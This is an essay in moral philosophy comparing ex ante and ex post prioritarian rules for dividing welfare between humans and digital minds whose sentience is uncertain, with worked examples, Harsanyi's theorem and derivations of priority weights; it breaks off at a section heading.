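# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism when it is uncertain whether digital minds are sentient

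## What are ex ante and ex post prioritarianism, and what does doubt about sentience add?

Prioritarianism is the view in moral philosophy that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Utilitarianism, by contrast, counts equal benefits equally, whoever gets them. Both views rank outcomes only by welfare, meaning how well each life goes for the one who lives it, but they disagree about how to add it up.

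Prioritarians disagree about how to handle risk. An ex ante prioritarian calculates each individual's expected welfare and gives extra weight to those whose expected welfare is low. An ex post prioritarian evaluates each possible outcome, giving extra weight to those who are badly off in it, and then averages over the outcomes. Philosophers and economists have debated the two views mostly with humans in mind.

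A digital mind is a computer-based system that might have experiences. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and on a common view, a system without it has no welfare. Someone dividing resources between humans and digital minds may therefore be unsure whether the digital minds can benefit.

### The Priority View

Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* made prioritarianism prominent. It starts from a case in which Thomas Nagel imagines having two children, the first healthy and happy, the second with a painful handicap. If the family moves to the city, the second child can get special treatment. If it moves to a suburb, the first child will flourish. Parfit gives the children's levels of well-being as 20 for the first and 10 for the second in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb.

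The suburb has the larger total, 34 against 30, so a utilitarian would move there. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, even though the help would do less good, and he called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit saw that one could favour the city without caring about equality as such, because one might think a benefit counts for more when it reaches someone at a low level of well-being. He compares this with mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they are, and would find it just as hard if nobody stood below them. He named this the Priority View, and it is concerned with each person's absolute level rather than the gap between people.

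The figures measure welfare, not money or medicine. Each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, so going from 99 to 100 benefits a person about as much as going from 9 to 10. Prioritarians agree that the two gains are equal but think the second matters more. In Parfit's phrase, welfare has "diminishing marginal moral importance".

Matthew Adler and Nils Holtug, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), give the now standard formula. Where a utilitarian scores an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare, w₁ + … + wₙ, a prioritarian adds up

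g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ),

where g, the transformation function, is strictly increasing and strictly concave. "Increasing" means that more welfare always makes an outcome better. "Concave" means that the curve flattens as it rises, so that equal steps in welfare add less and less. The square root is a common example, and Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, uses it for humans and AI systems together. With the square root, the step from 9 to 10 adds about 0.16 to the total and the step from 99 to 100 about 0.05.

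If g is the square root, the suburb comes out ahead, although Nagel favoured the city. The city scores √20 + √10, about 7.63, and the suburb scores √25 + √9, which is 8. The healthy child's gain from the suburb is five times the other child's loss, and the square root reduces that ratio only to about three and a quarter. A more sharply curved function such as −1/w favours the city, though narrowly, by −0.150 to −0.151. So prioritarianism is a family of views, one for each choice of g. Parfit thought that no principle settles how much priority the worse off should get, and that people have to use their judgement.

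Suppose two people have well-being levels of 10 and 2, and a change moves three units from the first to the second, leaving them at 7 and 5 and affecting nobody else. All prioritarians consider this an improvement, while utilitarians are indifferent. Prioritarian views also share a property called separability, which means that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. This lets us study a choice between a single human and a single digital mind without considering how well off everyone else is.

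John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism, since if we call g(w) "welfare", the prioritarian's sum becomes a utilitarian's. Adler and Holtug reply that the welfare scale has to be plausible before anyone decides how to rank outcomes, and that the two views disagree relative to such a scale. I think that has to be right if "a smaller benefit that matters more" is to mean anything.

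 The comparison of a human with a digital mind needs a scale that covers both, which is a good deal to assume.

### Where the weighting goes under risk

Decision theorists describe an uncertain choice by listing states, which are mutually exclusive ways the world might be. The chooser has a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each state, and the credences add up to 1. Each available act has a prospect, which pairs every state with the outcome the act would have in that state. An individual's expected welfare under a prospect is the average of their welfare across the states, weighted by the chooser's credence in each state.

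Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, gives the example of an act with a one in two chance of saving eight people and otherwise saving nobody. This act expectably saves four people, but it will actually save either eight or none. An expectation is an average over states and need not match what happens in any of them.

Writing E for the expectation, the two rules are:

- Ex ante: g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ]). Take each individual's expected welfare, apply g, then add up across individuals.
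- Ex post: E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)]. Apply g to each individual's welfare in each outcome, add up, then take the expectation.

The two rules can disagree even when only one patient is affected. Suppose a treatment leaves her welfare at 100 if it works and at 36 if it fails, with even odds, and that without it her welfare is sure to be 66. Her expected welfare with the treatment is 68. If the rules use the square root of welfare, the ex ante rule takes the root of expected welfare, which is about 8.25 with the treatment and 8.12 without it, so she should have the treatment. The ex post rule takes the root of each possible outcome and then averages, which gives 8 with the treatment (the average of 10 and 6) and 8.12 without it, so she should not have it.

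This follows because g is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a concave function's values is never higher than the function's value at the average. Making one individual's welfare vary more across states, while keeping its expected value the same, therefore lowers the ex post score but doesn't change the ex ante score.

If g is a straight line, the two rules rank prospects the same way. With g(w) = w, for example, both add up the same products of credence and welfare, the ex ante rule person by person and the ex post rule state by state, so they reach the same total. This is utilitarianism under risk, so utilitarians never have to choose between the two rules. Prioritarians do, and each rule has a drawback. The ex ante rule can rank a prospect lower even though it has the better outcome in every state, and the ex post rule can rank a prospect lower even though it gives everyone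 higher expected welfare.

Another option is Holtug's "factualist" prioritarianism, on which the better act is the one that will in fact have the better outcome, and how to act in ignorance is a separate, practical matter. This view is coherent, but it gives little direct help to someone who does not know whether a system is sentient and may never find out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes a rule that replaces each outcome with the single welfare level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then takes the expectation of those levels. Under that rule, the ranking of two acts can depend on people whom neither act could affect, so it loses some of the convenience of separability.

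### One human and one digital mind

In a simple example, one human is certainly sentient and has welfare h. One digital mind is sentient with credence p and has welfare w if it is sentient. There are two possible states, one in which the digital mind is sentient and one in which it is not.

| | Sentient (credence p) | Not sentient (credence 1 − p) | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | h | h | h |
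| Digital mind | w | 0 | pw |

Assigning a welfare level of 0 to a system that is not sentient is convenient but contestable, since such a system may have no welfare level at all. Setting g(0) = 0, as the square root does, is also convenient, because the second state then adds nothing for the digital mind.

The literature on prioritarianism does not seem to cover this case, so the results here come from applying the standard formulas to it. The ex ante total is g(h) + g(pw). The ex post total is p[g(h) + g(w)] + (1 − p)[g(h) + g(0)], which simplifies to g(h) + p·g(w). The human contributes g(h) under both rules, because nothing about the human is in doubt. The digital mind contributes g(pw) under the ex ante rule and p·g(w) under the ex post rule.

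Suppose w is 64, p is 0.25 and g is the square root function. The digital mind's expected welfare is then 16, so it contributes √16 = 4 under the ex ante rule. Under the ex post rule, it contributes 0.25 × √64 = 2. The digital mind therefore contributes as much as a human life certain to have welfare 16 under the ex ante rule, but only as much as one certain to have welfare 4 under the ex post rule.

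The gap widens as the credence p falls. With the square root, the ex ante value is 1/√p times the ex post value, so it is twice as large at a credence of 0.25 and ten times as large at 0.01. If p is 1, the rules agree because no uncertainty is left. These values are for the digital mind's whole welfare. They do not determine how much one more unit would be worth, because a rule can place a high value on the welfare a digital mind already has and a low value on adding to it.

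### Doubt about whether anyone is there

The formulas so far give the same results, 4 and 2, for the digital mind as for a human patient with a 25 per cent chance of ending up at 64 and a 75 per cent chance of ending up at 0. But if things go badly for the patient, there is a person whose life contains nothing good on balance, which is exactly the sort of person prioritarians worry about. Nobody is badly off if the digital mind turns out to be just a machine that isn't sentient.

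The expected welfare of 16 is odd for the same reason. For the patient, it averages two lives that one person might have, whereas for the digital mind it averages a rather good life with the absence of any life. There is no state in which that mind is a subject with welfare below 64. This raises the question of whether a prioritarian should treat such a figure as a sign of being badly off, which never arises with ordinary medical or economic risk.

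Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini isolate this sort of doubt with a thought experiment in *AI Wellbeing* (2025). Someone watching a video of what looks like a person in a room can win ten dollars by pressing a button that will torture the person, if the person is real. The viewer has a credence of 10 per cent that the video shows a real person rather than a robotic dummy that jerks about convincingly. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think pressing the button is clearly wrong, and they add that it would be quite reasonable to be at least 10 per cent confident that some present AI systems have welfare.

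Both prioritarian rules can agree with them about the button, but here the ex post rule gives the possible victim more weight, the reverse of the example with 64 units. This case needs a function other than the square root, which has no real value for negative numbers, because torture presumably takes its victim below zero. The function g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/10) covers suffering as well, is concave everywhere and still gives 0 at 0. Suppose the torture would leave a real victim at −10. With a credence of 0.1, the ex ante rule gives this a value of about −0.11 and the ex post rule about −0.17. By Jensen's inequality, the ex ante rule gives more weight to a possible life that is good, and the ex post rule gives more weight to one that is miserable, so neither rule is simply the more generous to digital minds.

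Doubt about sentience may also last. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that consciousness is so hard to study scientifically that better tests are unlikely to settle which AI systems have it. The dilemma he describes resembles the two states in the table. If people treat a sentient AI as insentient, they may do it great harm; if they treat an insentient one as sentient, they waste resources that could have gone to beings who can benefit. People find out whether a patient's treatment worked, but if McClelland is right, they may never learn which column of the table was the true one.

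He assumes that a being matters morally if and only if it is sentient. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the related idea that welfare requires consciousness, and think that a system with the right sort of beliefs and desires could have welfare without being conscious. A reader who agrees with them can use the same formulas, taking p as the credence that the system has welfare, whatever welfare requires.

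### What the existing debates leave out

Adler and Holtug restrict their encyclopedia entry to "all human persons". They call this restriction problematic because it excludes non-human animals, but they leave the extension to future research and do not mention digital minds. Their discussion of uncertainty also assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. That assumption could fail when sentience is in doubt, because the number of subjects may depend on whether digital minds are sentient.

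Hong comes closer by asking how to divide resources between humans and AI systems capable of enormous welfare, and he tests prioritarianism among other views. He grants in a footnote that any real decision of this kind would involve uncertainty about whether AI systems can have welfare, but he sets that uncertainty aside.

Philosophers who discuss uncertainty about sentience tend to leave out priority for the worse off. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) distinguish two ways of reasoning about beings that might be sentient. One is to multiply the possible harm by its probability. The other is strict precaution, which can mean giving up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, although the expected loss is only 5. An ex post prioritarian might also give up 10 units, but because whoever lost 500 would end up very badly off, and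 losses count for more at that level of wellbeing. An ex ante prioritarian applies g only after multiplying by the 1 per cent, and so has less reason to give up more than the expected loss.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical" for now, and *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues only that near-future AI systems have a "realistic chance" of mattering morally for their own sake. But the stakes could be very large. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that software is easy to copy, may run thousands of times faster than a brain and may be much cheaper to sustain, so digital minds could get far more welfare than humans from the same resources. In one of its examples, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a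 year.

Hong's example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. He supposes that the resources for one happy human life could instead sustain ten AI systems, each with a hundred times the human's welfare. If the systems were certain to be sentient, a utilitarian would count the ten as worth a thousand humans, and a prioritarian who takes the square root of each individual's welfare would count them as worth a hundred. If their sentience is uncertain, the ten are worth as much as the one human when the credence in their sentience is one in a thousand for the utilitarian, one in a hundred on the ex post prioritarian rule, and one in ten thousand on the ex ante rule.

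## Why can no prioritarian rule satisfy both Pareto and dominance?

No rule that ranks outcomes in the prioritarian way can satisfy both state dominance and ex ante Pareto, even when everyone concerned is a human whose sentience nobody doubts. State dominance is the principle that a prospect is better if it has the better outcome in every state of the world. It seems hard to deny, because there seems to be no need to find out which state is actual before choosing such a prospect. Ex ante Pareto is the principle that a prospect is better if it gives everyone higher expected welfare. It also seems hard to deny, because it is not clear on whose behalf anyone could object to such a prospect. The general proof that prioritarian rules cannot satisfy both principles leaves open whether the conflict remains when sentience is the only thing in doubt.

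### Carlie and Dave

Adler and Holtug prove this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy using two people, Carlie and Dave, and two equally likely states, such as a coin landing heads or tails.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Carlie 80, Dave 20 | Carlie 20, Dave 80 | 50 |
| Sure 50 | 50 each | 50 each | 50 |
| Sure 49 | 49 each | 49 each | 49 |

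In the first two rows, if the coin lands heads, Carlie has 30 units less with the sure 50 than with the gamble, and Dave has 30 more. Dave is worse off than Carlie under the gamble, so every prioritarian thinks 50 each is the better outcome. If the coin lands tails, Carlie and Dave swap positions, and 50 each is again better. The sure 50 therefore has the better outcome in both states, so by state dominance it is the better prospect. Yet each person's expected welfare is 50 under both prospects, which suggests that the two are equally good.

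Ex ante Pareto, as stated, does not cover ties, so the proof also takes a little welfare away from both people in the sure prospect. If the amount is small enough, the outcome is still better than 80 and 20, because a slight fall in welfare lowers the prioritarian total only slightly. With the square root as g, two lives at 49 add up to 14, while 80 and 20 add up to about 13.42, so 49 each is better in both states. State dominance therefore requires ranking the sure 49 above the gamble. Ex ante Pareto requires the reverse, because the gamble gives Carlie and Dave an expected welfare of 50 each, so no consistent ranking can satisfy both principles.

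How much welfare one can take away depends on g. With the square root, one can take away anything under 5 units each, because 45 each is as good as 80 and 20. With a less concave function, such as w to the power 0.9, the limit is just under 1 unit each. One can take away some welfare whenever the worse off get any priority, so even a prioritarian who is nearly a utilitarian faces the conflict.

The argument uses only the ranking of outcomes and the two principles. It doesn't depend on any particular rule for ranking prospects, so no new rule could satisfy both principles. The choice of rule only determines which principle to give up.

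The ex ante rule ranks the gamble above the sure 49, at √50 + √50, or about 14.14, against 14. This violates state dominance, because the gamble's outcome is worse by prioritarian standards whichever way the coin lands. The ex post rule ranks the sure 49 higher, at 14 against 13.42, but it violates ex ante Pareto because both people have higher expected welfare with the gamble.

The ex ante rule satisfies Pareto for single choices but not for every series of choices. Suppose that after the coin has landed it is still possible to switch to 49 each. One person is then at 80 and the other at 20, with no risk remaining, and any prioritarian using the square root would switch. Someone who applies the ex ante rule afresh at each step will therefore take the gamble and then always abandon it, leaving both people with 49, when sticking to the gamble would have given each an expected 50. Alexandrie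 (2023), in *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?*, mentions this sort of failure as a violation of a sequential version of ex ante Pareto, crediting Johan Gustafsson.

### The equally distributed equivalent

The third standard rule, the one that replaces each outcome with a single equally good welfare level for everyone before taking the expectation, has the forbidding name of expected equally distributed equivalent prioritarianism. For N people, the equivalent is the level w* for which

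N × g(w*) = g(w₁) + … + g(w_N).

With the square root, Carlie and Dave's gamble has an equivalent of 45 in both states, so it scores 45, less than the sure option's 49. Like the ex post rule, this rule satisfies state dominance but violates ex ante Pareto.

Adler and Holtug compare the three rules on four conditions:

| Rule | Expected utility | State dominance | Ex ante Pareto | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
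| Ex post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ex ante | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Equally distributed equivalent | Yes | Yes | No, unless all have equal welfare in each state | No |

A rule meets the expected utility condition if it gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and ranks prospects by their expected number. Any such rule satisfies state dominance, since a prospect with the higher number in every state also has the higher expected number. The ex ante rule violates state dominance, so it fails this condition too.

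Separability, applied to prospects, lets a chooser ignore anyone whom the choice cannot affect in any state. Adler and Holtug's examples include the dead and the inhabitants of distant planets. The third rule fails this condition, as we can see by adding a bystander to the patient's case. The patient's welfare will be 100 or 36 with treatment, at even odds, and 66 without it, while the bystander's welfare is the same whatever happens. If the bystander's welfare is 25, treatment scores 43.25 and no treatment 43.06, so the patient should have the treatment. If the bystander's welfare is 100, treatment scores 82 and no treatment 82.12, so she should not. It is hard to believe that the right treatment for her could depend on the welfare of someone it cannot affect, such as an ancient Egyptian.

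The equally distributed equivalent rule avoids an objection that Toby Ord raised against the ex post rule. In Ord's case, one prospect gives two people a wellbeing of 4 each if a coin lands heads and 100 each if it lands tails, while the other gives one of them 36 and the other 49 for certain. The risky prospect is equal however the coin lands, and it gives each person an expected wellbeing of 52. If the ex post rule takes the square root of each person's wellbeing, it ranks the risky prospect lower, at 12 against 13. It therefore favours the prospect that is less equal and gives each person less expected wellbeing. Alexandrie points out that the equally distributed equivalent rule ranks the risky prospect higher, at 52 against 42.25.

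The difference arises because concavity makes the ex post rule averse to inequality and also to risk, even when everyone shares the same fate. The equally distributed equivalent rule is still averse to inequality but not to shared risk.

Alexandrie adds that these are only two members of a large family of rules. One can apply any increasing function to the prioritarian total in each state and then take the expectation. The resulting rule keeps the prioritarian ordering of outcomes and meets the expected utility condition. Prioritarianism and expected utility together therefore do not imply the ex post rule, though philosophers have often assumed they do. But every rule in the family satisfies state dominance, so each violates ex ante Pareto in some cases.

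Answering Ord's challenge also has a drawback. Suppose Carlie and Dave's gamble changes so that both get 80 on heads and both get 20 on tails. Each has the same chances as before. The ex post rule scores the new gamble the same as the old one, but the equally distributed equivalent rule scores it 50 instead of 45. David McCarthy thinks the priority view requires that only each person's own chances matter, because Parfit's prioritarian is not supposed to care how people fare relative to one another. Alexandrie doubts that the view includes this condition, but shows that prioritarians who accept expected utility cannot combine the condition with a satisfactory answer to Ord.

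### Harsanyi's theorem

The conflict between Pareto and dominance comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), before the word "prioritarianism" existed. Mill and Sidgwick had taken for granted that the good is the sum of everyone's welfare. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) credit Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for this view.

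Suppose that a ranking of prospects for a whole group obeys expected utility theory, that the value of a prospect for each individual is also an expectation, and that the ranking respects ex ante Pareto, including for ties. Then, by the theorem, the value of a prospect for the group must be a weighted sum of its values for the individuals. If everyone counts equally, the weights are equal, and the result is utilitarian in form.

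The example of Carlie and Dave shows roughly why. If Pareto covers ties, two prospects that give everyone the same expected welfare must be equally good, so the gamble is exactly as good as the sure 50. Under expected utility theory, the gamble's value is the average of the values of its two possible outcomes. These differ only in who gets what, so if names don't matter, they are equally good and the average equals the value of either one. An outcome of 80 and 20 is therefore exactly as good as one of 50 and 50. The same reasoning works for any other numbers, so only the total welfare can matter, not how it is spread.

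Harsanyi's argument assumes that the group's ranking satisfies all of expected utility theory. Alexandrie credits Wlodek Rabinowicz with an example showing that a much weaker assumption, state dominance, is enough on its own to bring prioritarianism into conflict with Pareto.

Rabinowicz thinks prioritarians should give up the Pareto principle for prospects. In *Prioritarianism and Uncertainty* (2001), he separates this principle from the claim that an outcome is better if it is better for everyone, which prioritarians and utilitarians both accept. He thinks prioritarians have independent reasons to reject the extension to uncertain prospects. In *Prioritarianism for Prospects* (2002), he argues that the extra weight for the worse off belongs to moral evaluation and has no place when someone considers what is prudent for herself. If the two kinds of evaluation use different weights, a prospect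 can be morally better while being prudentially worse for each person it affects. This position is consistent, but a prioritarian who holds it may have to tell Carlie and Dave that the morally better choice is one that neither has reason to want for their own sake.

*Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico, 2006) shows that the problem also arises for other views concerned with equality. It compares a risky policy, which adds 900 units to the welfare of either Janet or John at even odds, with a policy that adds 400 to both. The risky policy gives each an expected gain of 450, so both would prefer it. Someone who applies a concern for equality to the final outcomes may still choose 400 each. For example, if Janet and John both start at 0 and g is the square root, 400 each scores 40 and the risky policy scores 30.

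The general argument covers any number of people and any continuous ranking of outcomes that favours equality. If an unequal list of welfare levels is assigned to people at random, with every assignment equally likely, everyone's expected welfare is the average of the list. Anyone who values equality will think it better for everyone to have that average for certain, or even very slightly less. But if everyone gets slightly less than the average, the random assignment gives each person higher expected welfare.

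Adler and Sanchirico side with the ex post approach. Its violation of Pareto looks less strange given their point that Janet and John are not both better off with the risky policy in either state, because the one who misses out on the 900 would otherwise have had 400. Both prefer the risky policy only before anyone knows who will win. They add that the conflict would disappear if welfare could be moved freely and without loss between people and between states. Carlie could then give Dave 30 units after the coin had landed, the gamble would be worth 50 to each of them whatever happened, and everyone would prefer it to 49. Actual compensation loses some welfare in the transfer, and some losses cannot be compensated at all.

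### How utilitarians escape

Utilitarians can satisfy both principles because what state dominance requires depends on which outcomes one thinks better. To a utilitarian, the gamble's outcome is worth 100 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while 49 each is worth 98. State dominance therefore favours the gamble, and so does ex ante Pareto.

In an example from Adler and Holtug, a gamble gives one of two people 81 and the other 25 in each state, while the alternative gives both 50. The gamble's total is higher in every state, at 106 rather than 100, so state dominance favours it for a utilitarian. A prioritarian who adds up the square roots of wellbeing gets 14 for the gamble and about 14.14 for the equal split, so for this prioritarian state dominance favours the equal split.

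Utilitarians can satisfy both principles because they are indifferent to how a given total of well-being is distributed. They must rank 80 and 20 as equal to 50 each, even when no risk is involved, and as better than 49 each. Anyone who thinks that moving 30 units from Carlie to Dave would be an improvement has already accepted the premise that produces the conflict between Pareto and dominance. Adler and Holtug call the trade-off the inevitable result of bringing a concern for equity into the ranking of outcomes, and that seems right. Satisfying both principles is a real advantage of utilitarianism, but it is only as attractive as the indifference to distribution it requires.

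### If expected welfare is not what a prospect is worth to a person

So far the argument has assumed Bernoulli's hypothesis, which says that one prospect is better for a person than another if and only if it gives her higher expected welfare. Many prioritarians accept it, including Rabinowicz, Adler and Holtug, but it can be questioned. Suppose Leila can have either a given level of welfare for sure or an even chance of ten units more or ten units less. Bernoulli's hypothesis implies that the two prospects are equally good for her. But one might think that a chance of losing ten units matters more to her than an equal chance of gaining ten, even though the units measure welfare itself and not money.

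Suppose the value of a prospect for a person is E[h(w)], where w is her welfare and h is an increasing function. Bernoulli's hypothesis is the special case in which h is linear. If h is strictly concave, a risky prospect is worse for her than getting its expected welfare for certain. The Pareto principle then becomes the claim that one prospect is better than another if it has a higher E[h(w)] for everyone.

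If h is the same function as g, the ex post rule satisfies all four conditions in the table. The ex post score is the sum of everyone's E[g(w)]. When h and g are the same, each person's E[g(w)] is also the prospect's value to that person, so a prospect that is better for everyone must have a higher score. If both functions are the square root, the gamble is worth about 6.71 to Carlie and to Dave, and the sure 49 is worth 7 to each. Both are better off with the sure 49, and the ex post rule also ranks it higher.

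The gamble still has higher total welfare in both states, 100 against 98, so a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare will choose it even though it is worse for both people. The Pareto argument for utilitarianism therefore counts against utilitarianism in this case.

But h and g must match exactly, apart from a change of units, because the conflict returns if priority is either too strong or too weak for people's own caution. Suppose h, which describes people's own attitude to risk, is the square root, so that Carlie and Dave each find the gamble as good as 45 for certain. Suppose also that g is the logarithm, which curves more sharply. The ex post rule then treats the gamble as equivalent to 40 each. If the alternative is 43 each, the rule rejects the gamble even though both people are better off with it. If the two functions are swapped, the rule recommends the gamble even though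 both people are better off with 43.

One way to guarantee that g matches h is to accept Harsanyi's theorem, deny Bernoulli's hypothesis and measure the good by the sum of everyone's h(w). If h is concave, this is the prioritarian formula, with g equal to h by construction. But priority for the worse off then depends on how cautious people should be about risks to their own welfare, and if they should be risk-neutral, there is no priority. Parfit thought that helping people at a low level of welfare matters more, which doesn't seem to depend on anyone's attitude to risk. If priority isn't derived from caution, it would be a remarkable coincidence for g and h to match exactly. This solution is therefore available to prioritarians who are willing to base their view on caution, but I see no reason for others to expect it to work.

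### When attitudes to risk differ

The match also requires everyone to have the same attitude to risk, since there is only one g. If people may reasonably differ, the conflict spreads to views that have nothing to do with priority. This is the subject of a trilemma that Nissan-Rozen sets out in *Weighing and Aggregating Reasons under Uncertainty*, between three principles:

- The Common Principle: a distribution is better if in every state it has both a higher total and a more equal spread.
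- Ex ante Pareto: a distribution is better if it is more valuable for each person.
- Pluralism about risk: in valuing a prospect for a person, one may give an outcome more or less weight than its probability.

Utilitarians, egalitarians and prioritarians all accept the Common Principle. Pluralism departs from Bernoulli's hypothesis differently from h, because it changes the weights on the outcomes but not their values. The example has two patients and two equally likely states.

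| Distribution | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Patient 1: 0, patient 2: 2.7 | Patient 1: 7, patient 2: 2.7 |
| B | 1.9 each | 4.9 each |

In both states B has the higher total, 3.8 against 2.7 and 9.8 against 9.7, and divides it equally between the patients. The Common Principle therefore favours B. Patient 1 is neutral about risk, so for this patient A is worth 3.5 and B 3.4. Patient 2 is averse to risk in a way that Lara Buchak's theory allows, and gives a one in two chance of an extra benefit a weight of only a quarter. B guarantees this patient 1.9 and offers an even chance of 3 more, so it is worth 1.9 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.65, while A is worth 2.7 for certain. A is better for both patients, so ex ante Pareto favours A.

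Adjusting patient 2's caution does not remove the conflict. Nissan-Rozen shows how to construct numbers that produce it whenever patient 1 is neutral about risk and patient 2 gives the two states unequal weights. Requiring everyone to have the same attitude to risk is not enough either, because the conflict can arise between people who all seek risk to the same degree. In Buchak's framework it disappears if everyone is equally cautious, but it would be odd to forbid anyone to be neutral about risk. Any digital minds among the patients would also have to share the humans' attitude.

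Nissan-Rozen does not choose between the three principles. Giving up pluralism restores Harsanyi's result, but it has awkward consequences if we measure what people receive in years of life, for example. Fifty more years for certain would be worth as much as an even chance of a hundred more years or death tomorrow. We can avoid this by including everything relevant in the description of the outcomes, such as the declining value of later years or the anxiety of not knowing when one will die. It is disputed whether every reason for caution can be included in the outcomes.

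Giving up ex ante Pareto looks more reasonable once the principle also conflicts with utilitarianism, which Harsanyi had used it to defend. But a Pareto principle restricted to cases without uncertainty would hardly ever apply, because nearly everything that people distribute has uncertain effects. Money may lose its value, a house may burn down, and a patient's body may reject a transplanted kidney.

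Nissan-Rozen suggests that pluralists could keep the Common Principle by supposing that a group has its own reasons, beyond those of its members, for wanting more welfare and a more equal distribution. They would then have to reject Pareto even for outcomes without risk, because a change could make a distribution better without being better for anyone in it.

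## How does a low credence in sentience change the priority owed to a digital mind?

On the ex post rule, a digital mind's priority is proportional to the credence that it is sentient. If the credence is 0.1, a small benefit to the system counts a tenth as much as it would if the system were certainly sentient. On the ex ante rule, the effect also depends on how well the system would fare if it were sentient and on how sharply g curves. A credence of 0.1 can leave a suffering digital mind with less than a hundredth of the priority it would have if it were certainly sentient. It can also give a flourishing digital mind more priority than a human who is as well off as the system would be if sentient.

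An individual's priority weight under a rule is the moral value of one small unit of extra welfare for them, after any discount for doubt about their sentience. For a human with welfare h, whose sentience nobody doubts, the weight is g′(h), the slope of g at h. This weight is larger for the worse off because g is concave.

### The two weights

Suppose a digital mind has welfare w if it is sentient, the credence in its sentience is p, and someone can give it a small benefit b that it will enjoy only if sentient. No published work seems to derive the weights for this case, but they follow from the ex ante and ex post prioritarian rules.

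- Ex post: the benefit raises the system's contribution to the total from p·g(w) to p·g(w + b), a gain of about p·g′(w)·b. The weight is therefore p·g′(w).
- Ex ante: the benefit raises the system's expected welfare from pw to pw + pb, and its contribution from g(pw) to g(pw + pb), a gain of about g′(pw)·pb. The weight is therefore p·g′(pw).

The ex post rule takes the priority the system would have if it were sentient and multiplies it by p, the probability that it is. The ex ante rule also multiplies by p, but it starts with the priority of someone at the system's expected welfare, pw, which is closer to zero than w, its welfare if sentient.

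For example, suppose a system has a welfare of 64 if it is sentient, the credence that it is sentient is 0.25, and g is the square root. A human with a welfare of 64 has a weight of 0.0625. Under the ex post rule, the digital mind has a quarter of that weight, about 0.016. Under the ex ante rule, its weight is a quarter of the 0.125 owed to someone at its expected welfare of 16. That is about 0.031, or half the human's weight.

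In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) considers an expected value principle for beings that may be sentient, on which we multiply the probability that they are sentient by the moral value they would have if they were. The ex post weight has this form if g′(w) is the moral value of a unit of welfare for a sentient being at w, but the ex ante weight doesn't, because the probability also changes the second factor.

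The ex ante rule gives the digital mind more priority than the ex post rule when w is positive, because its expected wellbeing, pw, is then lower than w and it counts as worse off. When w is negative, pw is higher than w, so the system counts as less badly off and gets less priority. The two rules give it equal weight when w is zero. These results hold for every strictly concave g.

### The same weights in the study of mortality risk

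Economists who study policies against fatal risks, such as limits on air pollution, already have formulas of this kind. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) compares several ways for a government to value small changes in a person's wealth or chance of survival. In the paper's model, a person survives the period with probability p. Her utility, which measures her welfare, is u if she survives and v if she dies. Both depend on her wealth, even v, since she may care about what she leaves to her heirs.

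In some of their results, v is zero, so wealth has no value to her if she dies. Their formulas for a small gift of money then reduce to p·g′(u)·u′ on the ex post rule and p·g′(pu)·u′ on the ex ante rule, where u′ is the extra welfare she gets from a unit of money if she lives. Apart from the factor u′, these are the digital mind's two weights, because she benefits from the money only if she survives, just as the digital mind benefits only if it is sentient.

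Adler and colleagues mainly study the value of raising p itself. On the ex ante rule, an extra percentage point of survival counts for more when a person's chance of survival is low. With the square root and v at zero, it counts three times as much for someone with a 10 per cent chance as for an equally wealthy person with a 90 per cent chance. Standard cost-benefit analysis has a similar feature, the dead-anyway effect. People who will probably die anyway give up little by spending their money on survival. On the ex post rule, the extra percentage point counts the same for both people. Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, explain that the ex ante value includes a priority factor that depends on expected utility, whereas the ex post value does not depend on the risk a person already faces.

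The ex ante rule therefore favours identified victims, such as a trapped miner who will almost certainly die without help. It treats a digital mind of doubtful sentience in much the same way because the calculation is similar, but an observer's doubt does not endanger the digital mind as a low chance of survival endangers the miner. A rescuer can also help the miner by raising his chance of survival, whereas finding evidence of sentience changes what people believe about the digital mind without making it any better off.

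In the lifetime model that Hammitt and Treich describe, someone who reaches old age has certainly lived through her earlier years, so the risks she ran in them no longer affect her priority. Doubt about sentience, by contrast, covers a system's whole history. Suppose a digital mind has run for sixty years and, if it is sentient, has had one unit of welfare in each. At a credence of 0.1, the ex ante rule counts those sixty units as six, so the digital mind gets the priority of a six-year-old child with the same yearly welfare, before the discount for doubt about its sentience. A sixty-year-old human with the same yearly welfare has had sixty units, and the ex post rule compares the two at sixty units each.

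### Digital minds that would be well off

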